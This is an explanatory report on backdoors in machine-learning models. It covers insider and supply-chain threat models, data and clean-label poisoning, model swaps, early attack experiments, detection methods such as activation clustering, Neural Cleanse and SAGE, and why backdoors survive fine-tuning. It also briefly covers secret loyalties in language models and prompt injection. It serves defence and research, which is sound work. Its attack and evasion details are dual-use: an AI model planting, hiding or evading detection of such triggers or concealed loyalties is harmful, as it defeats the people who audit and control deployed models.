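# Insider and supply-chain backdoors in machine-learning systems

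## Who can alter a model before it is deployed

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a sticker on an object in a photograph, a phrase in a text, or a date. On all other inputs the model performs as its owner expects, so the owner may deploy it without noticing the backdoor. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) demonstrated this with a road-sign classifier that mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign when the stop sign had a particular sticker on it.

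The term "backdoor" comes from ordinary software, where it means a hidden way into a program. A reviewer can, at least in principle, find and read the lines of code that create it. A model has no such lines because its behaviour depends on its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity* that poisoned training examples leave no obvious sign in these parameters of the kind that security tools flag in altered code. A good part of the defence therefore involves establishing who could have changed the model, when they could have done so, and what trace the change would have left.

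Someone inside an organisation may plant a backdoor in a model, or the organisation may take one in with a model that somebody else trained. Outsiders can also poison public data that the organisation later collects for training, which Banerjee and Aarne note requires no inside access. Here, an insider is an employee or contractor who misuses access granted for their work. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency uses a broader definition, quoted in *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (2025), which includes anyone who has or once had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. The agency's categories also cover careless staff, insiders who collude with outsiders, and contractors or vendors with privileged access.

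### From raw data to a released model

A hypothetical car insurer uses an image classifier to sort photographs of damaged cars into minor damage, major damage and write-offs. It built the classifier from a base model that it downloaded from a public repository. Every month it retrains the classifier on 50,000 photographs that 20 labellers have sorted by hand.

Customers upload the photographs with their claims. A data engineer gathers the photographs, discards the unusable ones and stores the rest in a fixed format. The labellers then record the class of each photograph. If they share the work evenly, each handles 2,500 photographs a month, or 5% of the set.

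Training turns the labelled photographs into a model. A program runs the model on an example, measures how far the answer is from the label (the loss), and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. It repeats this over the whole set, searching for the parameters that give the smallest total loss. The procedure doesn't check whether the labels are true, so the parameters fit whatever pairs of photograph and label the program received.

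In 2017 Gu and colleagues estimated that training a large image network from scratch took weeks of computing on many processors, while adapting an existing network took a few hours on a single graphics processor. That is why developers share and reuse pre-trained models, which have already been trained on general data. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and change. Fine-tuning is further training of a pre-trained model on a smaller, specific dataset. Transfer learning is the broader practice of building a model for a new task from one trained on another, usually by fine-tuning. Some users adjust all the parameters, while others adjust only the last few layers, which leaves most of the outside publisher's parameters unchanged.

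Developers pre-train a language model on a large amount of text, then fine-tune it, first on example answers and then on the judgements of raters. The raters are people who compare or score the model's answers, and the training favours the answers they prefer. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that both fine-tuning stages may deliberately draw data from a large number of people.

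Finally, somebody runs the new model on a test set, compares the score with a threshold and approves the release. The insurer repeats this process twelve times a year, and each round gives an attacker another opportunity. NIST lists three documented poisoning incidents from outside the laboratory: Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016, Google's Gmail spam filter, and the malware-sharing service VirusTotal. In all three, the attackers fed material to a system already in use, counting on the next update to absorb it. They used channels open to the public, so these cases show that retraining is a real weakness but provide little evidence about the risk from staff.

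### How a trigger gets into the parameters

*Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) distinguishes attackers who poison the training data from stronger attackers who control the training procedure or modify a pre-trained model directly. Data poisoning means altering training examples or their labels to change what the model learns, and *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) describes it as the most commonly studied method of attack. The poison fraction is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered, or *M*/*N* if *M* of *N* examples are altered.

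Suppose that 500 of the insurer's 50,000 photographs, a poison fraction of 1%, show a lightly damaged car with a certain sticker on it and are labelled "write-off". The dents do not predict this label, because similar dents are labelled "minor damage" in the other photographs. Training can reduce the loss on the 500 by giving the sticker heavy weight in favour of "write-off", and this does not raise the loss on the other 49,500, which have no sticker. If the pattern is frequent enough for training to pick it up, the model learns to classify cars with the sticker as write-offs, although nobody at the insurer asked for this rule.

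Gu and colleagues describe an attacker who can choose the network's design and would build two networks, one that classifies the image and one that detects the trigger, with a final layer that lets the detector's output override the classifier's. The customer usually fixes the design in advance, however, so the attacker has to find parameters that make that design perform both tasks. Training on poisoned data produces such parameters. A malicious trainer can also change the settings of the learning algorithm or write parameters into the model by hand.

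False labels can expose the attack, because anyone who opens one of the 500 photographs can see that the car is not a write-off. In a clean-label attack, the attacker changes only the examples, and their labels still look correct. NIST judges this the more realistic threat, although it typically takes more poisoned examples to work. It suits any system where outsiders supply the data and someone else labels it, as happens when the insurer's customers upload photographs.

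### Why a good test score is weak evidence

A test set consists of labelled examples that were not used in training. Gu and colleagues write the usual acceptance rule as *A*(*F*, *D*) ≥ *a\**, meaning that the customer accepts model *F* if its accuracy *A* on the held-out data *D* reaches a target *a\**. The target may come from experience, a simpler model trained in-house or a service contract. A backdoored model must also reach this target, or the customer will reject it. The attacker can achieve this without seeing the test set, by making sure the model handles ordinary inputs well.

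Two measures describe such a model. Clean accuracy is its accuracy on ordinary inputs without the trigger, and the attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which it does what the attacker wants. *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* (2026) defines them in terms that amount to the following:

- clean accuracy = P[ *ŷ*(*x*) = *y* ]
- attack success rate = P[ *ŷ*(*T*(*x*)) = *t*, given that *y* ≠ *t* ]

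In these formulas, *x* is an input, *y* its true class, *ŷ*(*x*) the model's answer, *T*(*x*) the same input with the trigger added, and *t* the attacker's target class. The condition *y* ≠ *t* excludes inputs that already belong to the target class. The first formula does not include *T*(*x*), so a model with 94% clean accuracy can have any attack success rate from 0% to 100%.

Suppose the insurer keeps a separate test set of 5,000 photographs and the new model scores 94% on it. If no photograph in the set shows the sticker, a clean model and a backdoored one can both score 94%. If five of them show it, the backdoor can lower the score by at most 0.1 percentage points, well within the sampling error of about a third of a point. A larger test set of the same kind would not help much, because the share of stickered photographs would be just as small. The test is even less useful if the insurer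 takes its test set from the same poisoned pool, because the stickered photographs then carry false labels and the backdoored model is marked correct for reproducing them.

Researchers measure a backdoor attack with a second test set that contains the trigger. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), for instance, poisoned 5%, 10% and 20% of the training images, left the ordinary test set unchanged, and added the trigger to a separate batch of test images. The insurer cannot build such a test set because, unlike the researchers, it did not choose the trigger and does not know what it is. It is also unlikely to come across the trigger in daily use, since a trigger must be rare in the normal operating environment for the attack to stay hidden, according to NIST's glossary.

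Because the trigger is rare, the attacker also has to make sure it reaches the finished model. NIST calls backdoor attacks the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the test data. In the insurer's case, a corrupt labeller gains nothing until a car with the sticker appears in a claim. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes exceptions in which the victim unwittingly activates the backdoor by fine-tuning a downloaded model or compressing it to run on smaller machines.

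### What each person can reach

*SoK* (2026) surveys attackers who collude across the machine-learning pipeline and lists eight roles they could hold, from the owner of the raw data through the providers of data, code and models to the client who uses the result. Inside a company, these roles correspond to jobs, and what a person can do varies greatly from one job to another.

| Position | What the person can change | What the victim sees |
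|---|---|---|
| Labeller | The labels on the examples assigned to them; usually not the examples themselves | A complete set of labels, in which false ones resemble ordinary mistakes unless a second person labels the same examples |
| Rater | Scores and preferences among a language model's answers | Ratings that can pass for differences of taste |
| Data engineer | Which examples enter the training set, their content, their labels, and the filters meant to catch bad data | A dataset of the expected size and format; a comparison with an earlier copy would expose the edits |
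| Training engineer | Training data as it loads, training code and settings, saved parameters | A normal-looking training run and a model that passes its test |
| Release approver | Which model file goes into service, which tests count, whether to waive one | A signed-off release; a checksum (a short fingerprint computed from the file) would expose a swapped file |
| Outside model publisher | All parameters of the base model, the accompanying files, and the published accuracy figures | A working model with a good score, and often no way to inspect the data behind it |

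The labeller has the least access but is probably the easiest to recruit. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026), which studies classifiers of network traffic, describes two ways in: infiltrating or bribing an outside annotation service, and uploading a poisoned dataset to a popular hosting site. Its attacker must be able to insert the trigger and flip the label. Whether a bribed labeller can do both depends on the tool they work with. At the insurer, a labeller who can only choose among three classes would need photographs that already contain a usable feature, or accomplices who send in claims with the sticker on the car. Even then, one labeller handles only 2,500 photographs, which limits the poison fraction to 5%, the lowest rate in the experiment with stamped images.

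A data engineer can carry out the attack without an accomplice in training. A training engineer doesn't need to put poisoned data in the company's store at all. Banerjee and Aarne are particularly worried about what they call a model swap, in which the attacker trains a poisoned model separately and replaces the legitimate one with it. The dataset, labels and training code would all pass a later inspection because none of them produced the deployed file. The person who approves the release has the last chance to catch the swap by comparing the file with the legitimate model, but could also be the one who arranges it.

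For language models, Banerjee and Aarne distinguish pre-training data, which outsiders can poison by publishing text on the open web, from the later fine-tuning and rating data, most of which comes from private sources and can be altered only with inside access. They think companies probably vet the private data less strictly, though they have not measured this. Their view is plausible because developers expect hostile material from the internet and tend to trust what their own staff and contractors deliver. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) adds that even leading developers acknowledge that they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a foreign intelligence service.

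An outside publisher can attack without entering the victim's premises. One type of access that Li and colleagues list is releasing an infected adapter (a small set of extra parameters that users download and attach to a larger model) and waiting for somebody to use it. Such an attacker cannot easily target a particular victim. The publisher of the insurer's base model may not know that the insurer exists, let alone which classes it sorts cars into. The usual safeguard is provenance, a checkable record of where data or a model came from and who changed it. Such a record can confirm that a file is the one the publisher released, but this offers little protection if the publisher is the attacker.

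### What does not count as a backdoor

Some poisoning only degrades a model's performance. NIST calls this availability poisoning and considers it usually detectable from standard performance metrics. Gu and colleagues cite an example from collaborative training, where an attacker who poisoned 10% of the data made the model misclassify a whole class 99% of the time. An ordinary validation set would have revealed the attack. Banerjee and Aarne call this kind of damage sabotage, and reserve "subversion" for cases where the model itself comes to serve the attacker. They count both backdoors and secret loyalties as subversion, and define a secret loyalty as a model's concealed disposition to advance one actor's interests. In its most developed form, a secret loyalty needs no trigger, so it is not strictly a backdoor, but the same people could plant it in the same way.

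Stealing a model's weights, or parameters, breaches confidentiality but leaves the original unchanged, while inserting a backdoor breaches the model's integrity. The same training engineer may be able to do either, but the two require different controls. A limit on downloads hinders theft but does not stop an engineer from editing the model in place.

Malicious code in a model file is easily confused with a backdoor in the model's parameters, partly because people use the terms loosely. NIST itself at one point describes supply-chain model poisoning as the addition of malicious code by suppliers. Some file formats allow a model to carry code that the computer runs when it loads the file. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists such files separately from altered parameters because the code can do harm without the model processing any input. A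 scanner can look for executable code, but a backdoor in the parameters consists only of numbers, so a clean scan does not rule one out. NIST says that scanning helps with some supply-chain risks but that poisoned models call for new methods.

Prompt injection means placing hostile instructions in text that a language model reads while in use, such as a web page it has to summarise. It resembles a backdoor because in both cases a phrase in the input sets off unwanted behaviour. One can tell them apart by giving the same input to an untampered copy of the model. An injected instruction may well work there too, but a backdoor trigger has no planted response to set off. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* treats a malicious example that exists only in one conversation as a temporary injection, not a durable backdoor. An instruction saved in an agent's startup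 file falls between the two. It can survive a restart, but it leaves the model's parameters unchanged, and anyone who finds the file can delete it.

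## The first backdoored networks and the first tests for them, 2017–2019

Two American groups published backdoor attacks on neural networks in 2017, with very different assumptions about the attacker. Gu and colleagues, at New York University, assumed the attacker ran the whole training process, as an outside contractor or the publisher of a pre-trained model would. A group at Berkeley assumed the attacker added a few pictures to a dataset without seeing the rest of it, which is roughly what one dishonest member of a data team could do. By 2019 other researchers had proposed several ways of finding or removing backdoors. These worked well on most of the 2017 attacks but much less well on some later ones.

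### Digits and road signs

Gu and colleagues began with MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and a small network that classified 99.5% of the test images correctly. They copied some of the training images, changed one or more pixels in a corner that is otherwise always dark, gave the copies false labels and retrained the network on the enlarged set. In one series, the trigger made the network read one chosen digit as another, and they tried all 90 pairs. The attack success rate never fell below 99.91%, and the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. In another version, the trigger made the network read every digit as the next one up.

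The attack still succeeded when the altered copies made up only 10% of the training set. A labeller would struggle to hide that many, but an outside trainer who controls the whole dataset has no need to limit their number.

The second experiment used 8,612 images of US road signs. The network had to find each sign and classify it as a stop, speed-limit or warning sign. The triggers were three stickers, each about the size of a Post-it note.

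| Attack | Clean accuracy, honest network | Clean accuracy, backdoored network | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every digit becomes the next one | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| Stop sign becomes speed limit, square sticker | 90.0% | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Stop sign becomes speed limit, bomb sticker | 90.0% | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Stop sign becomes speed limit, flower sticker | 90.0% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
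| Any sign becomes a random wrong class, square sticker | 90.0% | 86.4% | 98.7% |

In the last row, any wrong answer counts as a successful attack. Stickers on the signs also reduced the clean network's accuracy slightly, to 82.0%, compared with 1.3% for the backdoored network.

Average accuracy doesn't show some of the damage. In the network backdoored with the bomb sticker, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A customer who checked each class separately and knew how a network without the backdoor scores would have had reason to be suspicious, but most customers have no such network for comparison.

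Gu and colleagues also stuck a Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This single photograph shows that the trigger can work on a physical sign, but not how reliably it works.

Some parts of the backdoored networks responded specifically to the trigger. In the digit networks, some first-layer filters had specialised in detecting the altered pixels. In a road-sign network, three groups of neurons (the network's small computing units) in the last feature-extracting layer became active only when the sticker was present. Several later tests depend on this kind of separation between the parts that respond to the trigger and the rest of the network.

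### Reusing a backdoored model

A customer who wants to recognise Swedish signs might download the US network and adapt it. Gu and colleagues imitated this customer by keeping the layers that extract visual features and retraining the last three layers from scratch on clean Swedish signs, now in five classes. The adapted network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs, slightly more than the 72.7% of a network adapted from a US model without the backdoor. The backdoor survived the retraining on clean data, but on signs with the sticker it lowered accuracy by only about nine percentage points, from 70.2% for the backdoor-free network to 61.6%.

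The 25% drop reported in the paper's abstract comes from a strengthened version of the attack, in which the attacker amplifies the neurons that respond to the sticker before publishing the model. Accuracy on stickered Swedish signs then fell to 45.1%, 25 points below that of a network without the backdoor. Clean accuracy also fell, to 68.3%. The strongest setting in the paper gave 30.8% on stickered signs and 59.4% on clean ones, and a customer might well reject such a model. Later attackers designed backdoors to persist after reuse.

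Gu and colleagues also examined how people obtained pre-trained models. The most popular source was the Caffe Model Zoo, a wiki that listed 39 models for the Caffe machine-learning software. An entry typically linked to a page with a download address and a SHA1 hash, a type of checksum, which Caffe's download script checked. An attacker could edit the wiki so that an entry led to a backdoored file with a matching hash. An attacker could also break into the server that held the real file, or replace the file in transit over an unencrypted connection. In either of these cases the hash would no longer match, but someone who downloaded the file by hand might not check it.

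Some evidence suggested that people didn't check files against their published hashes. Twenty-two of the linked pages gave no hash. For one well-known model, the published hash did not match the file, and none of the 24 comments on its page mentioned this. Gu and colleagues suspected that the model's author had updated the file and forgotten to update the hash. They recommended that repositories require digital signatures, which would let users verify who had released a file.

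### How few pictures an insider needs

Chen, Liu and colleagues at Berkeley considered a company that uses face recognition to let employees into restricted rooms in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017). Their attacker does not know the network's design or parameters and has seen none of the other training data, but can add a few labelled pictures. They argued that compromising one member of an in-house data team would be enough.

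They tested this on about 600,000 images of 1,283 people, with separate pools for training, making the poison and testing. They counted an attack as successful only if the network classified the image as the target person with confidence above 85%. In the simplest attack, the trigger was one particular photograph of a face. Five slightly varied copies of it, labelled as somebody else, gave a 100% success rate in all ten repetitions. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 97.50% and 97.85%, compared with 97.83% for a clean network.

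Only near-copies of a single photograph trigger that backdoor. A trigger that anybody can wear requires more poisoned pictures; 57 pictures of faces with digitally added sunglasses gave a success rate of about 90%. Chen, Liu and colleagues also made the glasses so faint in the poisoned pictures that a reviewer would probably overlook them, then used them at full strength in the attack. With this method, 57 pictures still gave a success rate of more than 90% for large sunglasses, but only 7.25% for large black-framed reading glasses, which needed about ten times as many pictures to match the sunglasses.

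Five friends of the researchers then posed in real glasses. With 40 poisoned pictures in the training data, half of them real photographs of other people in the same glasses, the sunglasses triggered the backdoor in every photograph of two of the five. For the other three, the attack's success rate stayed below 100% even with 200 poisoned pictures.

Fifty-seven pictures in 600,000 is a poison fraction of about 0.01%, a thousandth of the 10% in the digit experiment. This comparison makes the attack seem to need a little less poison than it does, because all the poison goes into one person's class. A class in this dataset holds about 470 images on average, so 57 more would make up roughly a tenth of it. The insurer's three classes are far larger, and 57 photographs might be too few there. If 57 were enough, they would be about 2% of what one labeller handles in a month. However, the attacker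 in this experiment supplies both the picture and its label, whereas a labeller may control only the label. Researchers studied that case later.

Chen, Liu and colleagues also tried some simple defences. Counting the pictures in each class did not help, because the classes differed widely in size even before poisoning. Removing the 5% of images furthest from the average image caught none of the poisoned ones. Finally, they took a network that others had trained on clean faces and retrained only its last layer on the poisoned set. This made one trigger, a cartoon image blended faintly over the whole picture, much harder to plant, and the attack needed 1,154 pictures to reach a success rate of 92.7%. But another attack, which used five copies of a single photograph, still worked every time.

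### Finding poison in the training data

Pixels alone evidently did not separate the poisoned pictures from the clean ones. Two methods from 2018 instead use activations, the values that a network's neurons take when it processes an input. A backdoored network may classify both an undamaged car with a sticker and a wrecked car as write-offs, the first because of the sticker and the second because of the damage. This difference should be visible in the activations of the last hidden layer, just before the output.

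In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) train a network on the suspect data, run every training example through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer. For each class, they compress each example's activations to about ten numbers and use a standard clustering algorithm to split the examples into two groups. The algorithm produces two groups even when the data is clean, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them is suspicious.

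Their most reliable way of deciding is to remove one group, train a new network without it, and let the new network classify what they removed:

- score = *l* / *p*

Here *l* is the number of removed examples that the new network assigns to their labelled class, and *p* is the number it assigns to the most common other class. A score below 1 indicates poison. Suppose the insurer removes the 500 stickered photographs labelled "write-off", and the new network classifies 20 of them as write-offs, 450 as minor damage and 30 as major damage. The score is 20/450, or about 0.04. The defender learns that the group is poisoned and that the cars probably belong in "minor damage". In the experiments, poisoned groups scored between 0 and 0.13 and clean ones between 3.54 and 315.5.

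Two other ways to check whether a class is poisoned take less computation because they don't require training a new network. The defender can compare the sizes of the two groups, since a clean class tends to split into groups of similar size, while poisoned examples form a small group of their own. The defender can also measure how cleanly the groups separate, but two of the poisoned classes scored no higher on this measure than some clean ones.

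The method separated poison from clean data almost perfectly. On digits with 10% poison it classified 99.97% of the examples correctly, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. It made no mistakes on road signs, or on film reviews in which the trigger was an invented signature. It also worked when a class contained different things, such as sevens, eights and nines merged into one. To repair the network, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues gave the poisoned digits their correct labels and continued training. This took 14 passes over the repaired examples, while retraining from scratch took 80 passes over the whole set. On a mixture of clean and triggered digits, the error fell from about a third to less than 2%. But these datasets were heavily poisoned. In the road-sign experiment the backdoor did not work when poison made up 10% or less of the target class, so the method could not be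 tested there on smaller attacks.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, replaced clustering with a score for each example. They too train on the suspect data and collect the network's internal values for every example in a class, in their case from a late layer. They subtract the class average *R̄* from each example's values *R*(*x*ᵢ), and then find the direction *v* along which the examples differ most from one another. The outlier score of example *i* is its squared distance from the average along that direction:

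- *s*ᵢ = [ ( *R*(*x*ᵢ) − *R̄* ) · *v* ]²

If the class contains a consistent group of poisoned examples, they stretch it in one direction and lie far out along that direction. The defender must set an upper bound on the number of poisoned examples. The method then removes one and a half times that many from every class, highest scores first, and trains a new network on the rest. If the insurer suspected at most 500 poisoned photographs, it would discard 750 from each of its three classes, or 2,250 in all, of which at least 1,750 would be clean.

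Tran and colleagues also proved when removal along this direction is bound to work. Let *μ*_D and *μ*_W be the average internal values of the clean and the poisoned examples, *σ*² a limit on how much either group varies in any direction, and *ε* the share of poison in the class. The condition is:

- ‖ *μ*_D − *μ*_W ‖² ≥ 6*σ*² / *ε*

The squared gap between the averages must be at least 60 times *σ*² at 10% poison and 600 times *σ*² at 1%. The guarantee therefore weakens as the attacker uses less poison, and it disappears if the attacker can make the poisoned examples resemble the clean ones inside the network.

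They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes of 5,000 training images each, with 250 or 500 poisoned images in the target class. In the worst case in their main results, 250 images mislabelled as birds produced an attack success rate of 74.2%, and the method missed 57 of them. Retraining still cut the success rate to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a network trained without poisoned images. The method found every poisoned image in about half of the runs. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 92% and 93% after retraining.

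### Testing a model without its training data

The insurer could apply either method to its own photographs but not to the base model it downloaded, because the publisher does not supply the training data. In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), Wang, Yao and colleagues proposed reconstructing the trigger from the model itself. They reasoned that getting a model to assign any picture to the target class normally takes large changes to the picture, but in a backdoored model a patch the size of the trigger is enough.

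The defender treats each class *t* in turn as the possible target and searches for the smallest patch that sends clean images to it. The patch consists of a pattern *Δ* and a mask *m*, which determines how strongly the pattern covers each pixel of an image *x*:

- *x′* = (1 − *m*) · *x* + *m* · *Δ*
- minimise ℓ( *t*, *f*(*x′*) ) + *λ* |*m*| over *m* and *Δ*

The loss ℓ is small when the model *f* assigns the patched images to class *t*, and |*m*|, the sum of the mask's values, is small when the patch is small. The weight *λ* balances the two. Wang and colleagues adjust it during the search so that the patch works on more than 99% of the clean images.

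Once every class has its patch, the defender looks for an unusually small one. A patch's anomaly index is the distance between its size and the median size, divided by 1.4826 times the median of all such distances. If a patch is smaller than the median and its index is above 2, the defender marks its class as a backdoor target.

Wang and colleagues ran this test on six backdoored models for digits, traffic signs and faces, whose attack success rates ranged from 97.0% to 99.9%. All six had an index above 3, and all the clean versions stayed below 2. In a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, the test also flagged 23 classes that had no backdoor. Wang and colleagues regard such false alarms as harmless because the flagged classes are easy to attack anyway, but a security team deciding whether to reject a supplier's model may disagree.

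The reconstructed patch often differed from the planted trigger. In two models that Wang and colleagues obtained from another research group, it appeared in a different part of the image and was less than a fifth of the size. It still activated the same internal neurons as the trigger, so it was useful for finding and disabling them. The search takes longer for models with more classes. Searching the face model took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor, or 1.3 hours with a shortcut that drops unpromising classes early, and the full search on the largest models could take 17 days.

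Models with few classes are a different problem. Suppose the smallest patches for the insurer's three classes cover 105, 100 and 60 pixels. The median is 100, and the distances from it are 5, 0 and 40. The median distance is 5, so the third class, write-offs, has an index of 40 / (1.4826 × 5), or about 5.4. This is well above the threshold, but write-offs may just be the easiest class to imitate, and two other classes are too few to show what is normal. The smallest model in the experiments had ten classes.

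*Pick your Poison* (2023) reported that the search can stop at a poor solution and miss the patch triggers that Wang and colleagues designed it to find. The search can also find a working "trigger" for a class that nobody poisoned. In one example on CIFAR-10, the reconstructed patch for the class "airplane" looked like an actual airplane, so a clean model would have good reason to give that answer.

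Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, who had worked on BadNets, then developed a repair with another colleague in *Fine-Pruning* (2018). It builds on the observation that some neurons respond only to the trigger. The defender runs trusted, clean examples through the model and notes which neurons stay inactive. The defender removes these neurons one at a time until accuracy on the trusted examples has dropped by a set amount, then fine-tunes the remaining network on clean data. This eliminated the backdoor in most of the experiments where the attack had a chosen target class. In a road-sign attack meant to cause any wrong answer, it reduced the attack's success rate from 99% to 29%.

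An attacker who expects pruning can train the model to keep the backdoor out of idle neurons. Against this attacker, fine-pruning reduced the attack's success rate on road signs from 90% to 37%, and fine-tuning alone did equally well. Fine-pruning also does not show whether a model had a backdoor. When Wang and colleagues applied it to their own traffic-sign model, the model's performance dropped rapidly.

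### Who can run each test

| Method | Training data | Trusted examples | Who is in a position to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | All of it | None | The organisation that trains the model |
| Spectral signatures | All of it, with an upper bound on the amount of poison | None | The organisation that trains the model |
| Neural Cleanse | None | Correctly labelled inputs | Anyone who has the model's parameters, including a customer who downloaded it |
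| Fine-pruning | None | A clean set for pruning and fine-tuning | Anyone who has the parameters and may change them |

All four methods need access to the inside of a network, so a customer who can only send queries to a model cannot use them in this form. The two that examine training data suit a company that worries about its labellers and data engineers, but they would miss a training engineer who adds poisoned examples while the data loads or swaps the finished model file. Neural Cleanse and fine-pruning work on the model file and could catch both, if someone other than the engineer runs them on the deployed copy.

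Language models have far too many possible outputs to test each one as a backdoor's target, so inspecting their parameters has become a separate field of research.

### Poison with correct labels

All the attacks so far put false labels on the poisoned examples, and activation clustering depends on those labels being false. If the insurer removes a group of stickered cars that really are write-offs, the new network will classify them as write-offs. The score will then be well above 1, and the group will pass as clean.

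Simply placing the trigger on correctly labelled examples makes a weak attack, because the network can already predict the label from the damage to the car and learns little from the sticker. In 2019 Mądry, who had also worked on spectral signatures, published a stronger version with Turner and Tsipras in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*. They altered the poisoned images to make them hard for a network to classify, while the labels still looked correct to a person. Because the ordinary features were then less useful for predicting the label, the network learned to rely on the trigger.

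An attacker can plant a backdoor without influencing how the training data is labelled. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi et al., 2021) applied this idea to security companies that train malware detectors on files collected from the public. The attacker submits harmless programs that carry a hidden combination of features, and the company correctly labels them harmless. Malware with the same combination can later pass as harmless too. To choose the features, the attacker uses tools that explain a model's decisions and picks those that push the model strongly towards "harmless".

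*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures against poisoned images that had correct labels and no visible trigger. There were 100 poisoned images among 800. The conditions favored the test, which was applied to the class known to contain the poison and flagged more images than were poisoned. It still found none of the 100 for most pairs of classes, and almost half in its best case. The poisoned images lay close to the clean ones inside the network, so the guarantee of Tran and colleagues did not apply. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that a subtle trigger can also hide the poison. For example, clustering separates the poisoned examples poorly when the trigger is a single pixel in a CIFAR-10 image.

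### The tests in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use these early methods. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) adapts spectral signatures to models that process program code. Every attack it considers reached a 100% success rate, even when only 1% of the training data was poisoned. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) presents a backdoor that becomes active only after the victim fine-tunes the model. Its tests include Neural Cleanse, and it ranks the classes by patch size much as the original method did.

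*SAGE*, a 2026 workshop paper by Han, Atefi and colleagues on cleaning poisoned training data, makes the most pointed recent criticism. Han and colleagues group defences by what the defender must already know. Activation clustering and spectral signatures require no verified examples, but Han and colleagues say that such methods tend to discard large amounts of clean data to catch the poison. They cite an earlier evaluation of five methods for selecting clean data on CIFAR-10, which found that none was precise enough and that several did worse than random selection against at least one attack.

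Other defences compare the data with a trusted set of examples known to be clean, which is expensive to assemble. Han and colleagues give the size of this set as 1,000 for Neural Cleanse. In their evaluation, five defences of this type failed when less than 1% of the trusted set was poisoned, and one of them failed with a single poisoned image among 100. Human inspection is also unreliable, as 48 professional annotators who inspected poisoned data missed more than 86% of the examples with correct labels and slightly altered features.

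SAGE works from a small verified set that contains poisoned examples as well as clean ones. Han and colleagues first train a network on a separate collection of images so that similar images receive similar internal values. They keep this network fixed and compare every training example *x* with each verified example *j*:

- *P*(*x*) = Σⱼ exp( *τ* · sim(*x*, *j*) ) · *g*ⱼ / Σⱼ exp( *τ* · sim(*x*, *j*) )

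The value *g*ⱼ is 1 if example *j* is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, sim measures how similar two examples are, and *τ* controls how much more weight closer matches get. An example that mostly resembles verified poison gets a value near 1. The method fits no parameters to the verified set, so it cannot overfit a small set by memorising its examples.

Han and colleagues tested SAGE on seven kinds of clean-label poisoning. Three of these have no trigger and aim to make the model misclassify one particular image. SAGE found at least 480 of 500 poisoned examples against these three on CIFAR-10, held the attack success rate to 5% or less, and discarded under 2% of the training data. The other four were backdoor attacks. Han and colleagues report that SAGE was the only defence to suppress them effectively without discarding too much data. Another defence achieved a significantly lower attack success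 rate but removed so many examples that the final model's accuracy fell below 50%. They also found that spreading the verified clean examples evenly over the classes mattered more than having many of them.

These are good results on the kind of attack that defeated the early tests, but they come only from standard image collections, and the network that measures similarity had been trained on a closely related collection. The main limitation is that somebody must already have found some of the poison, so SAGE is better suited to cleaning up after a discovery than to detecting an attack in the first place. The insurer could use it if an investigator had confirmed a handful of bad photographs and wanted to find the rest. It would have to choose the investigator carefully, because an insider who certified poisoned photographs as clean would lower the scores of all the others that resemble them.

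## Backdoors that survive transfer learning, 2019–2022

A backdoor hidden in a downloaded base model can survive retraining on the user's own data, such as the car insurer's photographs. Retraining seemed to offer some protection at first. When Gu and colleagues adapted a backdoored US road-sign network to Swedish signs, the trigger lost most of its effect unless the attacker accepted lower accuracy on clean images. Between 2019 and 2021, several groups designed backdoors to withstand retraining, and in many of their tests the trigger still worked almost every time.

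Those success rates are out of date. The researchers attacked image classifiers and small language models, mostly Google's BERT from 2018, and only on tasks where the model picks one of a few classes. In a 2026 survey of fine-tuning security, Li and colleagues found that attacks which edit a model's parameters worked on earlier language models but had less effect on recent open-weight ones. Researchers now study persistence directly in current language models and agents. The explanation for why a backdoor can persist is less dated, since it applies to any network trained by gradient descent.

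### Why clean data may leave a backdoor in place

An ordinary backdoor ties the trigger to one of the model's output classes. Customers who adapt the model to a new task replace its output layer, which removes the attacker's class. A backdoor in the earlier layers can survive this change, partly because customers often freeze those layers so that training cannot alter their parameters. Yao, Li and colleagues noted in *Regula Sub-rosa* (2019) that tutorials from Google and Facebook suggested training only the last layer.

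Even without frozen layers, training on clean data may barely touch the parameters that matter to the backdoor. Training changes each parameter *θ* according to its gradient, which measures how much the loss *L* would change if the parameter changed slightly:

- new *θ* = *θ* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*θ*

The learning rate *η* sets the size of the step. If a parameter affects the output only when the trigger is present, changing it does not affect the loss on examples without the trigger. Its gradient on those examples is therefore zero, and the parameter does not change.

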